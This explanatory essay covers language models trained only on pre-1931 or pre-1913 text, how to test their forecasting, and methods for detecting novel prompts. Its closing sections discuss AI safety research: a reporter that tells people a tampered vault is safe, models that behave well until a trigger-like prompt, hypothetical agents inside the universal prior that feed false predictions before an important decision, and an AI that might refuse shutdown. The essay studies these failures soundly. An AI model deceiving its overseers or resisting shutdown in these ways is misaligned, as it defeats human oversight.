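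In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They measured the model's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Surprise here is the model's log loss on a description in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter of English. The average surprise rose for events after 1930, most noticeably for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

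Recent events might be harder to describe briefly, so the measurement needs a comparison with a modern model. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They then measured surprise on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, covering 1700 to 2025. For the models trained on old text, surprise began to rise around each model's cutoff. For Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, it stayed flat, then fell slightly for recent decades.

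The cutoff therefore affects the predictions, but the size of the rise is weak evidence of how well the models forecast. Suppose an 80-byte description of an event in 1957 scores 1.5 bits per byte, and an equally long description of an event in 1900 scores 1.0. The total difference is 40 bits, which makes the 1957 description about a trillion times less probable. An unfamiliar name such as "Sputnik" could account for much of that, even if the model gave a reasonable probability to someone launching a satellite. The levelling off may have occurred because 2000 was hardly more unpredictable from 1930 than 1960 was, or because descriptions from both periods contain about as many unfamiliar names.

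Modern phrasing is a less likely explanation for the rise, because modern writers presumably also wrote the descriptions of events before the cutoff, so their style should raise the surprise in every decade. Modern phrasing does lower these models' scores in general. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday multiple-choice questions in an older style, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth", TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

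### Later facts in the training text

It is hard to keep later facts out of old text, because libraries record wrong dates and editors add modern introductions and footnotes to old books. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus for anachronisms, but an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. Roosevelt was governor of New York in 1930, so a good forecaster might have guessed that he would become president, but the names of the laws would have been hard to guess. The 13-billion-parameter version also produced details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

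These leaks make the surprise measurement harder to interpret. The rise in surprise may have been steepest in the 1950s and 1960s because the 1930s and 1940s were easier to foresee from 1930, or because the corpus accidentally contained some text about those earlier decades.

Luo and colleagues looked for leaks by asking models about 1,744 of their events. Each question described an event and asked what it was and what year it happened. Another model judged whether the answer added correct information to the description, and whether it also gave the right year.

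| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff: information and year right | Events before the cutoff: information right | Events after the cutoff: information right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base model | 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base model | 1913 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, best instruction-tuned version | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |

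The low figures in the last column don't show that the corpus was clean, because the base models could give very little information even about events in their own training text. Levine and colleagues had found leaks by talking to the chat version of talkie, yet in this test it added correct information about roughly 9 of the 1,025 later events, and never with the right year. The test would also count a correct prediction of a later event as a leak.

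Tracing an answer back to the corpus can show whether it came from text that should have been excluded. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to later volumes of publications that had started before 1913. These volumes passed the date filter because their library records gave the year the series began.

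The chat version of talkie has another source of modern influence. Levine and colleagues first taught it to answer with material from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used one Claude model to rate its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this kind of training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles. The base model lacks this influence, so it is better for testing foresight, even though it is worse at answering questions.

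A family of models with different cutoffs would help to separate the effects. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes one such family, Ranke-4B, with 4 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens of training text and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. An event from the 1920s falls after the earliest cutoff and before the latest. If the 1913 and 1946 versions score the same description of that event, its style and length can't explain a difference between their scores. Göttlich and colleagues, who built Ranke-4B, say that it reproduces the beliefs and uncertainties of a period more reliably than prompting a modern model does. That is useful to historians, but a model can reproduce what people believed in 1913 without predicting what happened in 1914.

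### Learning Python from the prompt

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on text from before 1931 could write programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991. They put several randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples, then gave the model a problem from a standard programming test. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. The old-text models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, which includes a lot of code. The old-text models improved slowly as their size increased.

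All the correct programs were either one simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function by copying the encoding function and changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Old books discuss ciphers, so the model could have learned that decoding undoes encoding and applied this to an unfamiliar notation. But copying with one random change would sometimes give the same program, and the model had 100 attempts. A harder problem, such as undoing "multiply by 3, then add 5", would distinguish these explanations better, because the program has to reverse the order of the steps as well as the operations.

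Leakage is less of a worry here, because scanned books are much more likely to contain a stray footnote about Roosevelt than a Python program.

Dates explain only part of the gap between talkie and web-trained models. Levine and colleagues trained a second model on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computing as talkie. Talkie did worse on average, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 only roughly halved the gap on tests of knowledge. The researchers suspect that differences in subject matter and errors in the scanned text explain some of the remainder. In a controlled experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. If talkie predicts text about 1950 badly, part of the reason may therefore be that it learned poorly about 1920.

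### Forecasts and rediscoveries

Levine and colleagues want to measure how forecasts improve with model size and get worse further into the future. They planned to release a larger model, at about the level of GPT-3, in summer 2026. But in September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

Researchers in finance have tested models with much more recent cutoffs. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), Kelly, Malamud and colleagues chose investments using numerical representations of text from models that had seen only text available at the time. Their portfolios had robustly positive risk-adjusted returns, close to those of portfolios based on models that had also seen later text. This is good evidence that a model can remain useful after its cutoff. However, these models only represented text that someone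 else had written, which is much easier than writing a document from the future.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the more ambitious test of giving an AI system everything known before 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Even a small leak of later text could ruin this test, since one paragraph about curved space would give away the main idea. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) divides this kind of discovery into four steps and tests each separately.

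Passing the test also requires something other than accurate prediction. In 1911, someone who expected physics to carry on much as before would have been right about nearly every physics paper of 1915. If an ideal predictor were given the heading of an unspecified paper from that year, it would usually write an ordinary one. To get general relativity, the user would have to add details that make the theory likely, and those details might contain much of the discovery.

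### Which date a model assumes

A model trained on text up to 1930 may write as if it were an earlier year. If its corpus had equal amounts of text from each year from 1831 to 1930, a prompt with no clues to its date would have a 1% chance of coming from 1930. A request to describe "the coming years" could easily produce predictions about the 1890s.

Talkie's output gives some evidence of this. In one answer quoted in Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, talking pictures "will never replace silent films, but may supplement them". Hollywood had almost stopped making silent films by the end of 1930, so this view was already out of date at the cutoff. The bias can also be towards later dates. *Chronologic* (2026) finds that talkie is only modestly good at writing in the style of a named decade, and that its output tends to sound too modern when the prompt asks for nineteenth-century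 text. The likely reason is that more books survive from the later part of the period its corpus covers. Both results would make sense if talkie's output leans towards the dates that are common in its training text on the subject.

Training text also contains relatively little about the last years before its cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for decades. This may be why surprise in Luo and colleagues' test began to rise shortly before the cutoff.

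David Duvenaud, one of talkie's creators, said on social media that the model can't identify its own cutoff date, as far as the team can tell. Its statements about a second world war don't fit a single cutoff date. Highload's *Вінтажний чат-бот*, a Ukrainian report, says that talkie described such a war as unlikely in its output. A user quoted by Futurism got a prediction that one would break out in 1936, and Levine and colleagues got details of the real one. The wording of the prompt seems to determine which answer the model gives.

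Duderstadt and Helm (2026) point out in *A Model of the Language Process* that most training corpora have no explicit information about time, which makes it harder for models to learn how language changes. Date labels would give a model this information.

A model without a clear estimate of the date may not identify a prompt as being about something new. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes a model of Victorian English that received words such as "airplane", "computer" and "internet". The model connected "computer" with calculation and then with statistics, which *TimeCapsule* presents as interpretation by analogy. But "computer" already meant a person who does calculations, so the model may just have used that meaning. This explanation can't apply to "internet", which had no older meaning.

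### Forecasting and imitating forecasters

People in 1930 wrote a great deal about the future. A model that continues a prompt about 1960 can forecast from what it has learned about the world, or it can imitate a 1930 writer imagining 1960. Talkie's prediction that people would use "flying machines" for everyday transport could be either, since airliners did become common and magazine writers had long predicted it. Its claim that the sun will have stopped shining by 1999 looks much more like an imitation of a prophecy from an old book.

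One way to distinguish them is to compare the probabilities the model gives to a real event and a false one described in nearly the same words, such as "The president won the election of 1948" and "The president lost the election of 1948". Unfamiliar names and modern style would affect both versions equally. If the model gave the real outcome the higher probability in clearly more than half of many such pairs, and no later text had leaked into its training data, it would have some ability to forecast.

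Pairs like these should include events that surprised people at the time, but one wrong answer about such an event proves little, because a good forecaster in 1930 would also have got it wrong. Comparing how often events are predicted with how often they happen is more informative. If a forecaster gives 100 unrelated events a 20% chance each, about 20 of them should happen. Writers who imagine the future prefer dramatic events, so a model that imitates them should predict wars and rocket journeys far more often than they happen.

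Researchers could also ask a model for two ordinary documents, a magazine article from 1930 called "Life in 1960" and a property advertisement from 1960. A writer in 1930 who describes a kitchen of 1960 will explain the new machines in it, while someone selling a house in 1960 mentions the refrigerator in passing. If the model's advertisement explains such inventions to the reader, the model is probably still imitating the magazine writer. This test checks the voice of the text and, like Demski's consistency check, wouldn't show whether the predictions were correct.

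Talkie would probably do badly on the advertisement. It has trouble matching even the named decades that its corpus covers, and the corpus has no examples from 1960.

### The first prompts for an AI assistant

Users have already asked base models for a kind of document that didn't yet exist. OpenAI released GPT-3 as a base model in 2020. To get answers from it, users wrote the opening of a conversation between a person and a helpful AI, then let the model continue after the label "AI:". The format was fairly familiar, since GPT-3's corpus would have included conversations with simple chatbots. But ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022, and the corpus would have included no real conversations with an AI that could discuss almost any subject.

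People disagree about what such a model draws on. It might draw on descriptions of fictional robots and computers, or on the writing of human helpers, such as people who answer questions on forums. It might mostly follow the description in the prompt, which usually said that the AI was helpful and polite. Or it might predict what a real AI of that kind would write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* takes the last possibility seriously and argues that giving these prompts to a powerful predictor is highly unsafe, because the predicted AI may not be safe.

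All four accounts predict the same answer to most questions. A fictional robot, a forum user and a real AI would all say that the capital of France is Paris. The predictions are more likely to differ when the user asks the AI whether it minds being switched off. A model that draws on science fiction might refuse to be switched off, while one that draws on forum users might treat the question as a joke. Researchers could also replace "AI" with "librarian" in the prompt and see which answers change.

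Models trained on old text provide some evidence that a model can draw on the human helpers in its training text to answer questions. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned TypewriterLM on 1,030 examples with answers from text written before 1913, including catechisms, dialogues from Lucian and Dickens, and parliamentary debates. On 376 prompts, a modern model judged TypewriterLM's answers better 46.5% of the time than those of GPT-1900, another old-text model that had learned from answers written by a modern language model. A model can therefore learn to answer questions almost as well from old human writing as from a modern model's answers. However, Claude wrote many of the training questions, and fine-tuning changes a model more than a prompt does.

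The resemblance between GPT-3's imaginary assistant and later real ones isn't good evidence that GPT-3 predicted them. Developers wanted helpful and polite assistants and trained later models to behave that way, and the people who wrote GPT-3's prompts had similar aims.

The original experiment would be hard to repeat with a new base model, because the model's training text would probably include many real conversations with AI assistants. A model with an earlier cutoff would be more suitable. *Wieszcz-XIX* mentions ChronoGPT, a family of models with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by that year. Researchers could give the same assistant prompt to the 2019 and 2024 versions and compare their answers about being switched off.

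## Detecting that a prompt lies outside the training text

Researchers can tell from the dates alone that a prompt about the moon landing is new to a model trained only on text from before 1931. For most models and prompts, they need another method. A prompt can be new in its wording (random characters), its structure (a business letter written backwards, from the signature to the greeting) or its situation (the planning application for Neptune), and a method that detects one kind of novelty may miss the others. For example, a method that checks each sentence separately may miss the backwards letter, because its sentences are familiar.

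Researchers often score a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen novel input as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The score doesn't depend on how common novel inputs are, so a high-scoring detector can still produce mostly false alarms when novel inputs are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is novel, and a detector flags 95% of novel prompts and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would flag 95 novel ones and 4,995 familiar ones.

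### The probability of the prompt

A language model already gives every prompt a probability, so flagging prompts with a low one needs the least extra computation of any method. But the probability of a whole prompt depends mostly on its length. An ordinary email of 1,000 tokens at 3 nats per token has a total loss (negative log probability) of 3,000 nats, while ten random tokens at 10 nats each total only 100. Dividing by length removes this problem but leaves others. For example, loss per token is high for a list of surnames and low for a standard contract, though both are common kinds of text.

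Averaging surprisal over all tokens can also hide the unusual part of a prompt. If "Neptune" has a surprisal of 15 nats in a planning application of 500 tokens, it adds only 0.03 nats to the average, and ordinary applications probably differ by more than that. Flagging the single most surprising token would catch "Neptune", but it would also catch many unusual street names.

A high probability doesn't show that a text is ordinary either. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about $10^{28}$ sequences with 60 heads, so the chance of getting one of them is about 8%. The chance of 100 heads is less than one in $10^{22}$, so anyone who saw that result would suspect that it came from a different coin.

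Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that image models can also give unfamiliar data a high probability. They trained a model called Glow on small photographs of dogs, trucks and other common objects, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. Glow gave the house numbers a higher probability than new photographs of objects, with an average loss of 2.389 bits per dimension compared with 3.464. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. When they trained Glow on house numbers instead, it did not give the objects a higher probability. PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, much as a language model predicts text, also gave the house numbers a higher probability after training on objects.

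*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens particularly when the unfamiliar data is simpler than the training data. Repetition could have a similar effect in text. If a prompt repeats a random string 50 times, a model that copies well will have high loss only on the first copy, so its average loss could be lower than on ordinary prose.

One remedy is a typicality test, which flags a text if its probability is either too low or too high. A text $x$ of $n$ tokens passes if its average loss is close to the entropy per token, $H$:

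$$\left|-\frac{1}{n}\log p(x) - H\right| \le \epsilon$$

A coin that lands heads 60% of the time has an entropy of 0.673 nats per toss. A run of 100 heads has an average loss of 0.511, about eight standard deviations below the entropy, so a test that compares the two flags it. But 60 heads followed by 40 tails has an average loss exactly equal to the entropy, so it passes, although the order is obviously strange.

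In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained an LSTM on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The probabilities it assigned to sequences distinguished new classes from old ones with an AUROC of only 0.626. These probabilities depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which can be high in unfamiliar bacteria too.

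Ren and colleagues then trained a background model on the same sequences with some of the letters randomly replaced, typically 10% to 20%. The replacements destroy the finer patterns but leave the general mix of letters roughly intact. The score is the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{background}}(x)}$$

Suppose a familiar sequence has a log probability of −340 under the main model and −345 under the background model, while a new sequence with a more common mix of letters has −335 and −336. Judged by the main model's log probabilities alone, the new sequence looks more familiar. The log ratio between the two models is 5 for the familiar sequence and 1 for the new one, which correctly ranks the familiar sequence higher.

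The ratio raised the AUROC on bacteria to 0.755. At that level, a threshold that correctly classifies 80% of one group still misclassifies 47.4% of the other, compared with 66.1% without the ratio. The ratio helped much more on images, raising the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994. The image model, trained on pictures of clothes, had given handwritten digits a higher probability than new pictures of clothes, largely because the digits had more black background. Ren and colleagues tuned the method on other novel data, though, so a user may need some idea of what novel inputs look like.

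For text, using the ratio of a word's probability in the training domain to its probability in general text could partly correct for rare words. "Norwich" is rare in general but fairly likely in a Norfolk planning file, whereas "Neptune" is rare in general and probably even rarer in planning files. But "Neptune" would still be one word among 500, so it would probably have little effect on the score for the whole text.

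One might hope that a perfect model would make such repairs unnecessary. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that it wouldn't. For continuous data, a model gives a density, which is a probability per unit of some scale. If a function $f$ converts one scale into another, the density becomes

$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Suppose a factory makes square tiles with sides spread evenly between 1 and 10 cm. Every size has the same density when measured by side length, but a 1 cm tile has ten times the density of a 10 cm tile when measured by area, because the same difference in side length makes a larger difference in area for large tiles. A detector that flags low densities would therefore flag large tiles if it used area, but no tiles if it used side length. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of scale can produce almost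 any ranking of the data.

Text has probabilities instead of densities, so this proof doesn't apply to it directly. But Le Lan and Dinh point out a similar problem, which is that the probabilities depend on which texts count as the same. Suppose one text in 10,000 asks when a bank opens, and these questions are split equally among 1,000 wordings. Suppose also that one text in a million is a legal notice with a fixed wording. The notice is 100 times rarer than the question, but ten times as probable as any single wording of the question. Even if a model gave all these probabilities correctly, they would not determine which text is more unusual.

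Prompt probability works best for detecting new wording, such as random characters. It might detect the backwards letter, although most of the extra loss would probably fall on the first few words of each sentence. It would usually miss the application for Neptune.

### Searching the training text

If the training text is available, researchers can search it for the prompt. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine for corpora of a trillion tokens. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For "to be or not to be", the order is "be", "be or not to be", "not to be", "or not to be", "to be" and "to be or not to be". Both occurrences of "to be" are next to each other, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 halvings for a trillion positions.

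*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this engine to trace responses from OLMo, a family of models with public training data. It finds the longest passages in each response that occur word for word in 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. It keeps the passages that are long or contain rare words, and retrieves up to ten documents containing each one. This took 4.46 seconds on average for responses of about 458 tokens. When OLMo solved a mathematics competition problem, the system found one line of its calculation word for word in the training data. Liu and colleagues caution that a match doesn't show that the document caused the response.

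The same search would work on a prompt, but it would miss paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a match that would otherwise continue. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on passages of 7 tokens, but 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points worse on passages longer than 15 tokens. The measure was mean reciprocal rank, which is 100% if the true source always comes first and 50% if it always comes second.

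*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search that also finds passages with substituted, inserted or deleted words. It takes less than 0.3 seconds on a corpus of a trillion tokens or more, and it found test questions that earlier methods had missed in training corpora. The search should help detect light rewording, but it may miss a thorough paraphrase that shares too few words with the original.

Exact search is good at finding new wording, but ordinary prompts can have new wording too. The tenant's email about damp, for example, would contain no long match. Exact search can also miss unusual prompts. Every sentence of the backwards letter might have a match, as might most of the Neptune application, so a user who looked only at the matches would probably think both were familiar. Searching for documents that mention both Neptune and planning permission would work better, but the user would have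 to know which combination was new. Most developers also keep their training text private, so outsiders can't search it.

### Testing whether a text was in the training set

A membership inference attack uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular text was in its training set. The simplest version treats a low loss as evidence that it was. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested these attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. In most settings, the attacks barely did better than guessing, and small changes to a text greatly affected the result.

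Duan and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results. The models train on a very large corpus and go through it only a few times, so any one text has little effect on them. The boundary between texts inside and outside the training set is also fuzzy. For example, 30 newspapers might print the same agency story with small changes. If the corpus contains 29 versions, the 30th is outside the training set, but the model has effectively seen it.

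Stronger attacks compare the model with reference models trained for the purpose. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that one such attack, LiRA, easily beats guessing on pretrained language models. However, training the reference models takes a lot of compute.

Even a perfect attack would be a poor detector of novelty. Nearly every long prompt is absent from the training set, so the attack would give the same negative result for the email about damp, the backwards letter and the Neptune application. A positive result would show that the prompt isn't entirely new, but a negative result would be almost no evidence of any of the three kinds of novelty.

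### Distance between internal representations

A network's internal activity may reflect the meaning of a prompt as well as its exact words. A detector can therefore compare the activity on a new input with the activity on training examples. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance $d$, given by

$$d(x)^2 = \min_k\,(h(x)-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_k)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activity on input $x$, $\mu_k$ is the average activity on training examples of kind $k$, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the activity normally varies in each direction. A deviation of 10 is ordinary for a number in $h(x)$ that normally varies by about 10, but extreme for one that normally varies by about 1.

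Ren and colleagues applied this measure to the last layer of image and DNA classifiers. It distinguished digits from clothes with an AUROC of 0.942, but new bacteria from known ones with an AUROC of only 0.525, hardly better than guessing. They suggest this is because digits look very different from clothes, while the new bacteria are mixed in among the known classes on the family tree.

Representation distance could detect all three kinds of novelty, including a new situation, because a language model probably represents Neptune differently from Norwich. But the training text has plenty about both planning and astronomy, so the model's internal activity might look familiar even though the combination is new. The results on images and DNA suggest that a method can work very well on obvious novelty and still fail on subtler cases, but they don't show how often new combinations in text would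 look familiar.

### Disagreement between models and between samples

Copies of a model trained with different seeds can disagree on unusual inputs, so researchers can use disagreement among the copies as a sign that an input is unusual. Ren and colleagues averaged the predictions of several classifiers and flagged inputs for which no answer had a high average probability. This happens if the classifiers disagree or if each one is unsure.

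| Detector | AUROC, digits against clothes | AUROC, new against old bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 0.734 | 0.634 |
| Five classifiers | 0.839 | 0.682 |
| Twenty classifiers | 0.857 | 0.695 |

Going from one classifier to five helped much more than going from five to twenty. We would expect this if the classifiers share most of their inductive bias, because extra ones would then mostly repeat the same mistakes. Ren and colleagues also tried using five generative models and lowering an input's score when the models disagreed about its probability. This method achieved only 0.221 on the images, so measuring disagreement didn't fix the underlying fault in the probabilities.

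Training several large models takes a lot of compute. Sampling several answers from one model and checking whether they differ takes less. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this method with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They asked each model to write the same program several times and ran all the versions on the same test inputs. They counted two versions as the same interpretation if their outputs always matched.

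One task asked for the largest value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. The models' samples all gave the largest number of any kind, but the task's author had wanted the largest whole number. Because the samples agreed, comparing them did not reveal that the request was ambiguous.

With ten samples per task, the models settled on a single wrong interpretation for about one task in ten on MBPP, a set of simple programming problems. The rate rose to between 23% and 55% when the descriptions were deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. On LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems, it was 18% to 32% with the original descriptions and hardly changed with the altered ones. Disagreement among the samples still carried some information, since it was 2.79 times as high on average for the altered descriptions.

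Ten samples can also all match when the model has a substantial chance of giving another interpretation. If that chance is 26%, ten samples will all miss it about 5% of the time, because $0.74^{10}\approx 0.05$. A user would need about 300 matching samples to be 95% confident that the chance is below 1%. Richter and Papadakis estimate that taking 300 samples for each of the 378 MBPP tasks would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $13 for ten samples each. Going from 10 to 25 samples reduced GPT-4.1-mini's rate of unanimous wrong answers on the original MBPP tasks only from 11.1% to 8.5%.

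They also simulated a system that asks the user a question whenever the samples disagree. This raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on the ambiguous MBPP tasks from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% with the original descriptions. For 23% of the tasks, the system returned a wrong program without asking a question.

These descriptions were vague and not necessarily novel, but the same weakness should affect novel prompts. A trained model is a single hypothesis, and sampling from it repeatedly doesn't reveal what other hypotheses would predict. One copy of a model might always continue the Neptune application as a joke and another always as a council file. Each copy's samples would agree with each other, so only comparing the copies would reveal the difference. Comparing copies can therefore detect any of the three kinds of novelty, but only where the copies differ, while sampling from one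 model detects novelty only when that model gives substantial probability to conflicting continuations.

### Checking how the model reached its answer

A model might answer an unfamiliar prompt correctly because it still uses a procedure that works on familiar ones. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to detect this from the internal activity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

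In one task, the model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the first of the two names. Earlier research suggested that the model records whether the answer is the first or second name, then looks up that name. Researchers later found where the model stores this record by swapping parts of its activity between prompts and checking whether the answer changed as expected.

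To check an answer to a new prompt, they copy the stored record into several familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the record means "first name", then copying it into a prompt about Anna and Tom should produce "Anna". The more often the copied record produces the expected answer, the more likely the original answer is to be correct. Huang and colleagues call this counterfactual simulation. Averaging over familiar prompts estimates how strongly the stored value $V$ determines the answer $Y$, whatever the other details $B$ of the prompt:

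$$P(Y\mid V) = \mathbb{E}_B\big[P(Y\mid V,B)\big]$$

They compared it with two simpler methods. One used the probability the model gave its own answer. The other was a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's activity at the end of the prompt whether the answer would be right. The AUROC here is the probability that a method gives a right answer a higher score than a wrong one.

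| Task and change to the prompt | Model's own probability | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the object; names from another language | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Whether a price is in a range; lira sign instead of dollar sign | 0.793 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions; distracting text added | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
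| Following an instruction; prompt reworded | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten kinds of altered prompt tested. The probe did very well on familiar prompts in the price task, but its score fell to 0.627 when only the currency sign changed. A developer who had tested it only on familiar prompts would have had no reason to expect this drop.

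The method requires knowing how the model solves the task. Its advantage was small on the exam questions, where the researchers knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format. The altered prompts were also fairly close to the originals. The currency sign, for example, reduced the model's accuracy only from 96% to 91%. The method can help when the wording or structure changes but the task stays the same. It can't help with the Neptune application, which has no agreed right answer and for which nobody knows what procedure the model should use.

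### Why a warning doesn't identify the prediction

Most of these methods examine the prompt, not what the model predicts after it. A corpus search, for example, gives the same result for every model trained on the same corpus. It would have flagged "abaa" for all 20 ordinary transformers trained on $a^nb^n$, although they differed widely in how often they followed the counting rule.

The probability a model assigns to a prompt depends only on the model's predictions up to the end of the prompt. Two models can match on all of those predictions and still differ on what follows, as the two perfect models of the weather reports do after "rain".

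Representation distance has a similar limit. In Li and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, it helped predict where an effect would be strongest, but not what the effect would be. Kang and Wallace's two copies of Llama 2 defaulted to different answers on unfamiliar questions, so knowing that a question was unfamiliar would not have been enough to predict which answer a copy would give.

A novel prompt doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Ten networks trained only on shorter sums were tested on sums of two 100-digit numbers, which were equally new to all of them. The best network got nearly all of these sums right, and two got almost none right.

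Comparing several models is more informative because it shows some of the predictions that training could have produced. If the models disagree, a system could abstain, or a user could choose between their continuations. But the comparison can't show which continuation another model trained the same way would write.

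## Predicting safely when several hypotheses fit

Developers can't tell from a model's loss which hypothesis it has learned, so some researchers plan for the worst one that fits. A hypothesis could match all the training text and give harmful predictions only after prompts that have never come up. For example, a model might check ordinary bridge designs flawlessly, then approve a dangerous one the first time someone proposes a new kind of bridge. Similarly, Dubiński and colleagues' fine-tuned models seemed harmless on ordinary questions and misbehaved only when a prompt resembled their fine-tuning examples.

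### Two reporters with the same loss

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for people to follow. Part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. The system then carries out the sequence with the best-looking video. But a video can look good either because the diamond is safe or because someone has tampered with the camera. To predict the video correctly in the second case, the system presumably has to represent the tampering internally. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want to add a second output, called the reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

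Developers would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. At least two reporters would fit those cases. One, the direct translator, converts the system's internal representation of events into human terms. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. People are right about all the simple cases, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

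Mistakes in the training answers would favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 yes-or-no questions and get 20 wrong, and each reporter gives a probability of 0.99 to its own answer. The human simulator predicts the mistakes too, so its total loss is lower by $20\ln 99$, or about 92 nats (133 bits). If training favoured shorter descriptions, the direct translator would have to be more than 133 bits shorter to make up for this. Careful labelling can at best remove this disadvantage.

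Developers could instead add a term to the loss that favours the direct translator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to changes in the system's internal state. However, a reporter could make its answers vary more without making them more truthful, by using that internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible.

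*Eliciting latent knowledge* counts a training method as a failure if anyone can describe a plausible case in which it learns the wrong reporter, however unlikely that case is. Failing this standard is therefore weak evidence about how often the method would go wrong in practice.

### Hypotheses that contain agents

The human simulator gives wrong answers without having any aims, but Paul Christiano has argued that Solomonoff's mixture of programs, often called the universal prior, gives weight to hypotheses containing agents that have aims. Xu argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that a very simple program can specify a universe with regular laws in which goal-directed agents arise. These agents might realise that people in another universe use the universal prior to make decisions. They could make their own universe output accurate predictions of that other universe for years, and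 then a false one just before an important decision.

How much weight such a program would have depends on its length. To predict what a particular camera will record, an honest program needs the laws of physics and directions for finding the camera. The other program needs its own laws and a rule for reading its output, but no directions, because the agents can work out which camera matters. Suppose each set of laws takes 500 bits, the directions take 300, and everything else in the agents' program takes 200. The agents' program is then 100 bits shorter, so it starts with $2^{100}$ times the weight. If everything else took 400 bits, the honest program would have that advantage instead. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

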